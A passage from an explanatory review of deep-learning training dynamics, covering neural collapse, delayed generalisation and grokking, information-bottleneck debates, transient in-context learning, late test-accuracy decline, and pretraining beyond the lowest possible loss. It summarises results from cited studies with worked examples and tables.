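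Cross-entropy favours collapse because it penalises low scores for the correct class more than it rewards high ones. If the correct class outscores the wrong one by 2 on one example and by 4 on another, the average loss is 0.073. If it leads by 3 on both, the average loss is 0.049. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews proofs that extend this idea to the full geometry. The proofs treat the last-layer activations as numbers that training can set freely, and show that the collapsed arrangement has the lowest loss when the activations and weights are limited in size. Because this model leaves out the images, it can't predict where the activations of new images will land.

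### What changed after zero training error

Papyan and colleagues trained three common architectures on each of seven image datasets. They used 25 learning rates for each combination of architecture and dataset, or 10 for ImageNet, for a total of 480 models. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. For each combination, they kept the model with the best test accuracy in the last epoch. Because some of the datasets contain wrong labels, they counted the training error as zero once the network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly (99.6% for ImageNet).

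All four properties strengthened as training went on, and the variation within classes kept shrinking well after that point. The table shows test accuracy in per cent at zero training error and in the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
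| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations and fell in the other three, including two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the largest dataset. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points.

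Papyan and colleagues also measured robustness, using an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. They divided the size of that change by the size of the image. From the time training error reached zero to the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is ten times the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the average gain.

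These gains are weak evidence that collapse itself helps. The learning rate was also falling over the same period. Papyan and colleagues cut it tenfold after a third of training and again after two thirds (after a half and three quarters for ImageNet). Such cuts reduce noise in the weights and often improve test accuracy by themselves. Choosing the models with the best final accuracy also favoured runs that improved towards the end. A comparison at a constant learning rate would have been more informative.

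### Does collapse cause generalisation?

In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the late gains to growing margins, the distances between training images and the boundaries between classes. When the training error first reaches zero, some images still lie close to a boundary. As the loss keeps falling, training moves them away from it and towards their class means. Gao and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the test error falls as the margins grow.

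They also found that equally collapsed networks can have very different test accuracies. The geometry fixes the angles between the class means, but not which class sits at which corner or how the whole figure is turned. Networks that differed only in these respects generalised differently, even though all had 100% training accuracy and almost the lowest possible training loss.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect collapse to grokking through the variance within each class on new images. If v is this variance and m is the distance from the class mean to the boundary with another class, the chance of confusing the two classes is at most v/(v + m²). With m = 0.5, reducing v from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to about 4%. They also show that for a network of given complexity, the gap between the variance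 on training images and on new ones shrinks as the number of training images per class grows.

In their analysis of gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the training loss becomes small after about 1/η steps. The variation within classes becomes small after about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the timescale of weight decay. The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network that narrows from layer to layer, and a particular kind of starting point. It shows only that collapse happens by then, so the evidence that collapse comes late is experimental.

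In one such experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on MNIST with initial weights eight times the usual size, a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01. The learning rate and weight decay together set a timescale of 100,000 steps. The network fitted its training data much earlier, but the variation within classes fell only as test accuracy rose. By step 100,000, test accuracy was 88%. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier.

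Despite this close correlation, collapse is probably not required for late generalisation, though it often accompanies it. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) intervened on collapse, which is a better test of cause than correlation. They pushed some networks towards collapse and prevented it in others, and the two groups generalised equally well. When they instead steered networks away from flat solutions, generalisation came later, even on datasets where grokking doesn't normally occur. They measured relative flatness, which accounts for the scale of the weights. They also proved, under standard assumptions, that collapse makes a network flatter by this measure, which would explain the correlation.

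### Collapse on new data and in earlier layers

Most measurements of neural collapse use the training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also measured it on test images, using the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means. They trained several architectures on five datasets until the training loss was below 0.00001. The ratio became very small on the training images for most combinations of architecture and dataset, but it never became negligible on the test images.

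Full collapse on test data is implausible. If a network mapped every new image exactly to the mean of its correct class, it would classify as well as the data allow, even after training on only ten images.

Training and test collapse can move in opposite directions. Hui and colleagues trained the same kind of network on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, stopping each run at a training loss of 0.000001. With more data, the training images were less collapsed, the test images were more collapsed, and accuracy was higher. This is partly because training stopped at a finite time. With unlimited training, they would expect the training images to collapse fully for every dataset size. But the result means that an engineer can't use the degree of collapse in the training data to judge how well a network generalises.

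Layers nearer the input collapse later and less than deeper layers. In a preliminary run by Hui and colleagues on 1,000 MNIST digits, the last of three hidden layers collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, found a similar pattern in networks with six hidden layers, averaging over ten random seeds. Once training was under way, collapse was stronger in deeper layers, and it increased with further training in every layer.

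### Collapse can make a network less useful for other tasks

Collapse removes differences between images that share a label, and a later task may need those differences. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, animals and objects. If collapse gives every image in a group the same last-layer activations, a classifier that uses only those activations can't tell a cat from a frog, and it can get at most 20% of the ten-way labels right.

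Hui and colleagues tested a milder version with eight of the CIFAR-10 classes. They trained a network to label images as animals or objects and saved checkpoints during training. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on the eight original classes, starting from the saved weights in every layer except the output layer. The more collapsed the checkpoint was on its original training images, the lower its accuracy after fine-tuning. The same happened when they trained a network to separate odd from even digits and then fine-tuned it to name the digits. However, the more collapsed checkpoints had also trained for longer, so other late changes, such as larger weights, could have contributed.

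Research on networks that learn several tasks in sequence offers a mechanism for this loss of features. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) argue that once the output weights have lined up with the class means, gradient updates affect only the directions that the class means span. Ten classes span just nine directions, while the last layer may have hundreds. Features in the remaining directions receive no gradient, so they stay as they are unless weight decay is used, in which case they shrink steadily at the rate it sets. The theorem concerns images from classes outside the current training data, which are the images that matter for transfer.

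Transfer to other datasets doesn't always suffer. In *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, Wang and Palmer (2023) studied networks trained to give similar activations to images of the same class and different activations to images of different classes. They applied one trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet to CIFAR-10 without retraining it. The CIFAR-10 images formed a noisier version of the collapsed geometry, and most of the information about their classes fitted into about 70 dimensions. They conclude that training past the plateau made the representation more general.

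The number of labels could account for much of the difference. The means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can span 999 directions, while the means of two classes can span only one. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different training objectives.

### Units that go silent for whole classes

The simple geometry of the class means can hide growing complexity among individual units. In November 2026, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto reported a sharp rise late in training in the number of units that were dead for a class, meaning that they output zero for every training image of that class. They trained networks with 4,096 ReLU units in each hidden layer for 300 epochs, using squared-error loss. The table gives the average share of last-layer units that were dead for a given class.

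| Dataset | Before training | Partway through | Late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| FashionMNIST | 21% | 10% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 3% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 6% | 56% |

Most of these units still responded to other classes. On the first three datasets, between 51% and 79% of the units in the layer were dead for at least one class but not for all. On CIFAR-100, this was true of all but one of the 4,096 units.

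One possible explanation is that ReLU units can't output negative numbers. Class means made of non-negative numbers can be far apart if each class activates a different set of units, while the rest output zero for that class. But Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto didn't vary the activation function, the loss function or the weight decay, and they describe their results as purely correlational. ReLU units can also die for reasons unrelated to collapse, since some were dead before training began.

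The pattern of correlations between units, meaning how strongly each pair varies together, also became less consistent within a class late in training, while the differences between classes grew and remained uneven. The trend persisted when the units that were dead for many classes were excluded. It may still be compatible with neural collapse, even though it looks like the opposite, because correlation ignores the size of the variation. As the representations of a class's images converge to one point, the remaining variation becomes tiny, and its pattern may have little effect on the output.

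### Do networks fit first and compress later?

An older claim describes the late phase in terms of mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose there are eight equally likely images, four in each of two classes. If a layer gives each image a different activation, the activation reveals 3 bits about which image it is and 1 bit about the class. If the layer instead gives one activation to every image in the first class and a different one to every image in the second, the activation still reveals 1 bit about the class but only 1 bit about the image, so the layer has discarded the 2 bits that the task doesn't need.

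In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that a layer of a deep network first gains information about the labels, in a short fitting phase, and then loses information about the input, in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the noise of stochastic gradient descent and argued that it helps the network generalise. If they were right, most of training would simplify the network's internal representations.

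This is hard to measure because a network without randomness usually gives every input a slightly different activation, so strictly speaking no information about the input is lost. For continuous inputs, the mutual information between inputs and activations can even be infinite. To get a finite number that changes during training, researchers either add noise to the activations or sort them into bins and treat all values in a bin as equal.

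Binning can make representations look compressed when they aren't. Suppose a single unit multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the inputs are ±0.25, ±0.5, ±1 and ±2. With w = 1, the eight outputs fall into different bins of width 0.1, so the information estimate is 3 bits. With w = 10, the outputs are all above 0.98 or below −0.98, so they fill only two bins and the estimate drops to 1 bit, although all eight outputs still differ. A ReLU unit gives 2 bits at both weights, because it sends the four negative inputs to zero and, since it doesn't level off for large inputs, keeps the other four in separate bins. Cross-entropy encourages weights to grow, and in a tanh network that growth can look like a loss of information.

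Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that networks don't generally go through separate fitting and compression phases, and that compression doesn't require batch noise and isn't generally needed for good generalisation. Networks with tanh units compressed their representations, but similar ReLU networks mostly didn't and still generalised well. Compression also occurred with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks discarded it while they were fitting the data rather than in a later phase.

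The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same contrast. In the ReLU version of the original network, information about the input seemed to rise throughout training in every ReLU layer. It fell only in the last layer, whose activation function levels off at both ends.

In a response quoted in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), defenders of the theory said that its critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) gives this reply some support. It used estimators that adapt to the range of the activations, and found compression even in networks whose activation functions don't level off. But the amount of compression varied between activation functions and between random starting points, and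 penalising large weights increased it. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

Newer methods haven't settled the question. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reduces the inputs and activations to a few dimensions before estimating their information. Its test network showed no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to differ between layers. The first switch to compression came when the loss began to fall faster, not when it levelled off. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports compression for five activation functions, but it uses a redefined measure, so its results don't show that the original claim was correct.

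Neural collapse offers a more reliable version of the idea for the last layer. Sakamoto and Sato rescale the activations and add noise of variance s². They prove that the information a layer holds about the input, beyond what the label reveals, is at most the within-class variance divided by 2s². This limit falls when the classes contract on new data, whatever the activation function. But it also depends on the chosen noise. A within-class variance of 0.01 gives a limit of 5 nats if s² is 0.001 and 50 nats if s² is 0.0001.

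Their measurements on MNIST fit the theory. The unneeded information fell along with the variation within classes, and it fell sooner with stronger weight decay. Some of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information, but a second measure of dependence showed the same trend. The evidence now favours late compression in the last layer of classifiers that collapse. It doesn't support a general rule that every layer of every network first fits and then compresses.

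### Rank keeps falling after grokking

In networks that grok, researchers often measure simplicity by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix really uses. A matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … give its strength in each direction. Dividing each squared value by the sum of all the squares gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

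Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.4, because the first direction dominates.

Truong tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a list of activations. In the main experiments, small networks without attention learned addition and multiplication modulo 59. Truong held the weight norm at a chosen value in each run and trained for 200,000 steps, long past the jump in test accuracy. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, the effective rank fell from about 50 at the jump to about 7 at the end. Across the runs that generalised fully, the effective rank at the jump was typically 3 to 5 times its final value.

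Measuring effective rank when networks begin to generalise can also miss differences between them. Two groups of addition networks with slightly different norms had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at that point. By the end, the first group's rank had fallen only to 42, while the second's had fallen to 12. The first group's test accuracy had also stalled near 99%.

Truong counted the compression as finished when the rank had covered 90% of the distance from its value at the jump to its final level. By this definition, compression finished a median of 17,000 steps after the jump for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. Stricter or looser definitions changed the lag, but it was always at least 10,000 steps.

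The effect was smaller in a one-layer transformer without normalisation. Its effective rank at the jump was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value, and the median lag was about 27,000 steps. This evidence is weaker because the transformer grokked erratically and only 16 of the 21 runs with a fixed norm reached 90% test accuracy.

Normalisation strongly affected how much of the compression happened before the jump. In a transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the total fall in rank was complete by then. Adding LayerNorm and changing nothing else reduced this to 25%. Truong's test contradicted one natural explanation, that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of its activations and so lets it generalise before its embedding has simplified. With the criteria for success fixed in advance, Truong normalised only the scale of the embedding's output, and the share was 90%, much the same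 as without normalisation. The comparison used few random seeds and runs of at most 60,000 steps, so its direction is more reliable than its exact percentages.

These results conflict with earlier work by Yunis and colleagues, who found that networks reached low-rank solutions at the same time as their validation loss dropped. The disagreement may arise partly because Yunis and colleagues measured all the weight matrices, while Truong followed mainly the embedding. Truong also cites a study in which a measure of how well the network's waves had synchronised reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before the jump. Different aspects of a representation can settle at different times, so it may not become simple at any single moment.

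Truong is the paper's only author, and all of its tasks are toy problems, so other groups would need to repeat the measurements, preferably tracking several measures in the same run. If the lag also occurred in larger models, it would affect when to evaluate them. The rank may still fall after a long flat stretch. In some runs with weak weight decay, the effective rank stayed near 22 after the jump. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4.

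## Can an ability be lost while the training loss stays low?

A network can lose an ability while its training loss stays low, at least if the network is small. In one well-studied case, a transformer learns to use the examples in its prompt and later stops using them. In a newer and less certain case, a network generalises after a long delay and then gets much worse on test data. Both networks keep getting all or nearly all of their training examples right. Their training data stays the same, unlike in ungrokking, where the training set shrinks.

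### In-context learning can appear and then fade

In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to do a task, without any change to the weights. If a prompt reads "blick 7, dorf 3, blick", a model can answer 7 even if it never saw "blick" in training. In-weights learning relies on what training has stored in the weights.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) designed a task that a network could solve in two ways. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight labelled drawings and then a ninth that the network had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could look for a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the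 labels instead.

Two tests distinguished these strategies. One randomly relabelled the characters in each prompt as 0 or 1, which made memorised labels useless. The other left the character being tested out of the prompt, so only memorised labels could help.

Chan and colleagues had earlier used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning peaked and then gradually disappeared, while accuracy on the test of memorised labels slowly rose. This was surprising because every training prompt contained the information needed to answer correctly, so there was no obvious need to memorise anything.

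The network labelled all its training sequences correctly, but its training loss was still slowly falling. The case therefore shows that an ability can disappear while the loss improves. It doesn't show whether this can also happen on a strict plateau. Losing an ability while the loss falls may be worse for an engineer, because a falling loss looks like a good reason to keep training.

Networks of different depths lost the ability at about the same rate. Increasing the number of characters made the decline more gradual. So did making some characters much more common than others, as words are in natural language, although very uneven frequencies prevented in-context learning from appearing at all. Singh and colleagues did not train any large language models, but the ability also faded when they replaced the drawings with word representations from LLaMA, a family of language models.

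### Two strategies that share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines why a network acquires in-context learning if it eventually loses it. The study used a transformer with only two layers. Each prompt contained two labelled drawings and a query drawing for the network to label. One of the labelled drawings showed the same character as the query.

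They found that a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network had memorised which label belonged to which character, but it could use this knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The table compares the two strategies for a network that learned in training that character A has label 24 and character B has label 25.

| Prompt | Query | Answer by in-context learning | Answer by the hybrid |
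|---|---|---|---|
| A is 24, B is 25 (as in training) | A | 24 | 24 |
| A is 0, B is 1 | A | 0 | a guess |
| C is 24, D is 25 | A | a guess | 24 |
| A is 25, B is 24 | A | 25 | 24 |

The last row shows which strategy controls the output when the two give different answers. Early in training, the network mostly followed the prompt and answered 25. Both strategies were then present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the network ended up answering 24. This change doesn't affect accuracy on the training task, because both strategies give the same answer there.

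The two strategies share most of their mechanism. Both use attention heads, which move information between positions. For in-context learning, first-layer heads copy information about each drawing to the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then find the label whose drawing matches the query and copy that label to the output. For the hybrid, second-layer heads still find a label and copy it, but first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues think the first-layer heads learn to turn each label into a typical image of its character, though they could not confirm this directly.

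Swapping weights between checkpoints supports this account and shows that the switch happens almost entirely in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint behaved almost exactly as it had with its own second layer, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

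The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could work, the network stayed at a high loss for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the final second layer from an ordinary run. So the hybrid slowly develops a part that in-context learning needs. But if the hybrid has fully formed, in-context learning doesn't appear later, even on data that would normally produce it.

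### Why the faster strategy loses

Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a small model with four vectors. Vector a stands for the part that only in-context learning uses, d for the part that only the hybrid uses, and b and c for the shared parts. The loss is

L = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

Here E₁ is the error of in-context learning, which depends on a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid, which depends on d, b and c. The errors are multiplied because one good strategy is enough to solve the task. The constant μ is a small handicap for in-context learning, and the last term is a penalty for using both strategies at once.

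In their simulation, a had 20 components and d had 160. This made d slower to learn, so in-context learning came first. Both μ and α were 0.1. When E₁ reaches zero, the first term of the loss is therefore still 0.1 × E₂, and training can lower it further by learning the hybrid. As d grows, the penalty pushes a back towards zero. Losing a does not raise the first term once E₂ is zero, because that term is then zero whatever the value of E₁. If μ is zero, in-context learning alone brings the first term to zero, and in-context learning persists.

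In the real network, the handicap probably comes from imperfect matching. In-context learning has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, while the hybrid matches it with a fixed label. Even if both strategies always choose the right label, a less exact match can make the network slightly less confident, which raises the cross-entropy loss.

Singh and colleagues therefore changed the data so that the matching drawing in the prompt was identical to the query, and in-context learning then persisted. With the same change, in-context learning also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer network from the 2023 experiments. That result is less conclusive because, even without the change, the ability had not faded completely in the large network by the end of the run.

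Penalising large weights can also preserve the ability. In the 2023 experiments, a penalty on the squared weights stopped in-context learning from fading over the period tested, but the knowledge stored in the weights faded instead, until little or none remained. This suggests that in-context learning needs a smaller weight norm than stored knowledge does. If so, the circuit-efficiency theory of grokking would predict the same outcome. But a stronger penalty made in-context learning fade again.

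The basic finding is well supported. According to Singh and colleagues, both Anand and colleagues and He and colleagues have reproduced the fading in other settings. But the fading may not always be permanent. In one variant of the two-layer network, with additional layers of ordinary units and fewer drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then came back.

### Test accuracy that falls again after grokking

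The other case is networks that have already grokked. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. This is close to the setup Liu and colleagues used to produce grokking on images, but Prakash and Martin continued training for 10 million steps, or two million passes through the data.

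The network fitted its training data within 100,000 steps, and its test accuracy peaked at around a million. By 10 million steps, test accuracy had fallen to about 50%. Prakash and Martin call this late decline anti-grokking. (*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* uses the same word for something else, a run in which grokking never occurs.)

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports a similar decline in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% across checkpoints in the grokking phase and 68% in the late phase. According to the abstract, test accuracy in both networks "collapses back to chance", but the results don't support this. At late checkpoints, the MNIST network still got about 50% right, where chance is 10%, and the transformer got about 60% right, where chance is below 1%. The MNIST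 network's training accuracy was 99.2% at the final checkpoint, slightly short of perfect.

A later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), drops the claim about chance but reports the decline in more runs. The decline appears in the average of ten MNIST runs, in the average of two modular-addition runs, and in two runs of an eight-layer language-style model that had to combine pairs of made-up facts. So it isn't specific to one random seed, though it is much smaller than the first description suggests.

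Weight decay largely prevented this decline. With a decay strength of 0.01, the MNIST network's test accuracy slipped slightly after its peak and then stayed close to it. At the learning rate used, 0.0005, the weight-decay clock is 200,000 steps, and the run lasted about 50 times that long. The eight-layer model also used some weight decay, but its clock was 10 million steps and its run lasted only 1.5 million. Decay had little time to take effect, so that run doesn't show that the decline can happen despite substantial weight decay.

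The modular-addition network still showed signs of its original algorithm late in training. At the peak, three frequencies accounted for about 89% of the variation in its embedding, much as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. At a late checkpoint, the same three frequencies were still the strongest, but their share had fallen to about 12%. The correct answer also still had the highest score when averaged over all pairs of numbers. The general circuit may therefore survive but be obscured by a lot of interference, which would be roughly the reverse of the cleanup phase in grokking.

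### Can the weights reveal the decline?

Prakash and Martin want to detect this kind of decline from the weights alone, since people who download a model often have neither its training data nor suitable test data. They randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix with N rows, then compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where W is the shuffled matrix. For a matrix of ordinary random numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range in which nearly all of these eigenvalues fall. Their main signal is an eigenvalue clearly above that range, which they call a correlation trap.

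Shuffling the weights destroys any pattern in their arrangement, so a trap must come from their values, such as a few extremely large ones. For a 200 × 200 matrix whose entries have variance 1, the upper edge of the range is 4. A single entry of size z produces an eigenvalue of at least z²/200, so one weight of 30 is enough to create a trap.

Their second signal, α, uses the unshuffled matrix. It measures how quickly the number of eigenvalues falls as their size increases. In their theory, the best value is 2, and lower values indicate overfitting. The table gives results for the MNIST network without weight decay and for the modular-addition network.

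| Measure | Before generalising | Around peak accuracy | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: traps in the first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition: traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Modular addition: average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The results for α are inconsistent. α fell during the decline on MNIST but rose during the decline in modular addition, where it returned almost to its value before grokking. According to the 2025 paper, α alone could identify all three phases, but the 2026 papers rely mainly on traps.

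Traps did better because they appeared only late in both networks. One table in the 2025 paper lists one trap per layer at peak accuracy, but the paper's text and another table contradict this, and the later papers list none. But the number of traps varies a lot. The 7.5 in the table has a standard deviation of 5.6, and one late MNIST checkpoint had about 38 traps across its three layers.

The cause of the traps is only partly clear. In the paper that added the modular-addition results, Prakash and Martin traced them to a few extremely large weights. A shift in a layer's mean weight could also produce an outlier, but when Prakash and Martin later subtracted each layer's mean at that checkpoint, an average of 36.4 of the 38.2 traps remained. Setting the largest weights to zero, one for each trap, reduced the number to 22.8, so a few dozen extreme weights, out of nearly 200,000, account for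 a substantial share of the traps.

Removing traps during further training improved test accuracy, which is some evidence that they do harm. From a checkpoint with 50.3% test accuracy, 3,000 more epochs of ordinary training gave 50.8%, while training with repeated trap removal gave 64.5%. But reducing the largest weights instead gave 58.9%, so more than half of the improvement didn't require finding traps.

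Some traps are harmless and some help the network. Prakash and Martin can estimate how strongly a trap affects the output by removing it and feeding the network random inputs, but they need labelled test data to learn whether the effect is good or bad. They also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models that OpenAI released in 2025, but they haven't tested whether these traps affect generalisation. The number of traps in a large model is therefore not yet much use for judging how well it generalises.

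### Is numerical error to blame?

The softmax rounding failure that Prieto and colleagues described can't explain the MNIST result, although rounding errors are an obvious possibility to check in a run of 10 million steps without weight decay. The network used squared error, which needs no softmax, and 64-bit arithmetic.

Rounding is harder to rule out in the transformers. In modular addition, the strongest wave in the output scores was about seven times larger at the late checkpoint than at the peak, and large scores cause the softmax to fail. The eight-layer model used mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with only 16 bits. Repeating both experiments with a 64-bit loss calculation would show whether rounding is responsible.

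The optimiser could be responsible even without rounding errors. AdamW can keep taking sizeable steps when the gradients are tiny, and without weight decay some weights can grow very large. This would fit both the extreme weights and the protective effect of weight decay, but it is only a conjecture. The 2025 paper lists other optimisers among the things that still need testing.

The evidence for anti-grokking still comes from the same two researchers, one of whom, Charles Martin, develops WeightWatcher, the software that counts the traps. This calls for more caution about the detector than about the decline, which shows up in an ordinary plot of test accuracy. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) discusses the finding but doesn't test it, because its runs ended by 50,000 steps. A replication would take little compute, since the main MNIST run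 took about 11 hours on a single graphics card.

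## Does the same thing happen in language-model pretraining?

Something similar happens in controlled experiments on artificial text, where language models keep getting better at other tasks after their pretraining loss stops falling. On real text, the evidence for long-delayed generalisation is weak. Models acquire different abilities at different times, but most of what researchers have measured looks like ordinary gradual learning.

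A network that groks modular addition trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text once or a few times. The language model's loss also has a floor well above zero and usually keeps falling slowly instead of stopping.

These differences change what late generalisation could mean. Most batches contain new text, so a language model predicts held-out text about as well as its training text, and there is little gap between the two to close. But the model's internal representations can still become more useful for downstream tasks (those other than predicting text, such as answering questions).

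### Training past the lowest possible loss

To train a language model to a true plateau, researchers need to know the lowest loss it could reach. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from three sources whose probabilities they could compute: a random grammar, a chain of hidden states, and OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The lowest possible losses were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865, respectively. Liu and colleagues define the saturation regime as the point where a model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so its loss can't fall further.

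Liu and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words. The supply of new text was unlimited, so the models couldn't overfit. Each trained for more than 30,000 steps, until its loss converged. They then tested the models' internal representations with a linear probe, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains only a new output layer.

Downstream accuracy kept rising after the loss had converged in two models of different sizes. The smaller model, with 41 million weights, was trained on the grammar and tested on identifying hidden grammatical categories. The larger, with 235 million weights, was trained on OPT's text and tested on judging whether a sentence answers a question. The larger model's result has no error bars because repeating the run would have cost too much.

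The trace of the Hessian also fell after convergence, while accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points in a 235-million-weight model trained on the grammar and by 4.0 points in a smaller model trained on the hidden-state text.

Liu and colleagues also compared models that reached almost the same loss in different ways. They trained one with an extra objective designed to harm its downstream performance. Another was a hypothetical lookup table that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities. The accompanying table gives linear-probe accuracy on two tasks from the grammar.

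| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy. A model can therefore predict text perfectly without representing its structure in a useful way.

The harmful objective also raised the Hessian trace from 8.0 to 19.3. Among ordinary models with nearly equal losses, larger ones had lower traces and higher accuracy. The correlation is consistent, but the harmful objective and model size could each affect accuracy in ways unrelated to flatness.

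The ordinary model's loss was still 0.008 above the floor, so slightly better predictions could explain part of the late gains. They are unlikely to explain much, because two models differed by almost 7 points in accuracy when their losses differed by only 0.002.

### Why the noise doesn't disappear

Batch noise persists in a language model even after its training loss stops improving. For example, a model with one weight, θ, could predict coin tosses by assigning heads the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Once it has learned that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the gradient of its loss is −0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. These gradients average to zero over many tosses, but each toss still moves the weight.

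The variance of this gradient is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The second derivative of the average loss is 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.09. Whenever a model's probabilities are exactly right, the variance of the gradient noise in each direction of weight space equals the curvature in that direction. Label noise has the same structure, so Liu and colleagues could apply the drift theorem of Li, Wang and Arora to language models without adding errors to the data.

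The weights again drift towards a lower Hessian trace, but with batches of B examples the drift is B times slower than with a batch of one. At a learning rate of 0.01, the batches of 4,096 in these experiments would lengthen the timescale from about 10,000 steps to 41 million. The experiments also used AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover and which normally includes weight decay. So the theorem makes a drift towards flatness plausible, but it doesn't explain how fast the trace fell.

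In a simpler setting, Liu and colleagues proved that flatness helps. Each text has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and a one-layer model has to fill in a hidden bracket. The model can do this by counting the brackets or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Counting is the flattest solution, and it also carries over to a new task, measuring the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets.

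Liu and colleagues note that reaching the saturation regime on large collections of real text would have taken too much computation. Their experiments therefore show what can happen on a plateau at the lowest possible loss, which ordinary pretraining doesn't reach.

### Equal losses on real text

Later work on real text confirms that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in ability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, trained models with 130 million to 3 billion weights on mixtures of sources such as web text, mathematics and code. Two models can have the same average loss even if one has weights close to the best weights for every source and the other has weights far from all of them. Chen and colleagues expected the model with the closer weights to do better on new tasks.

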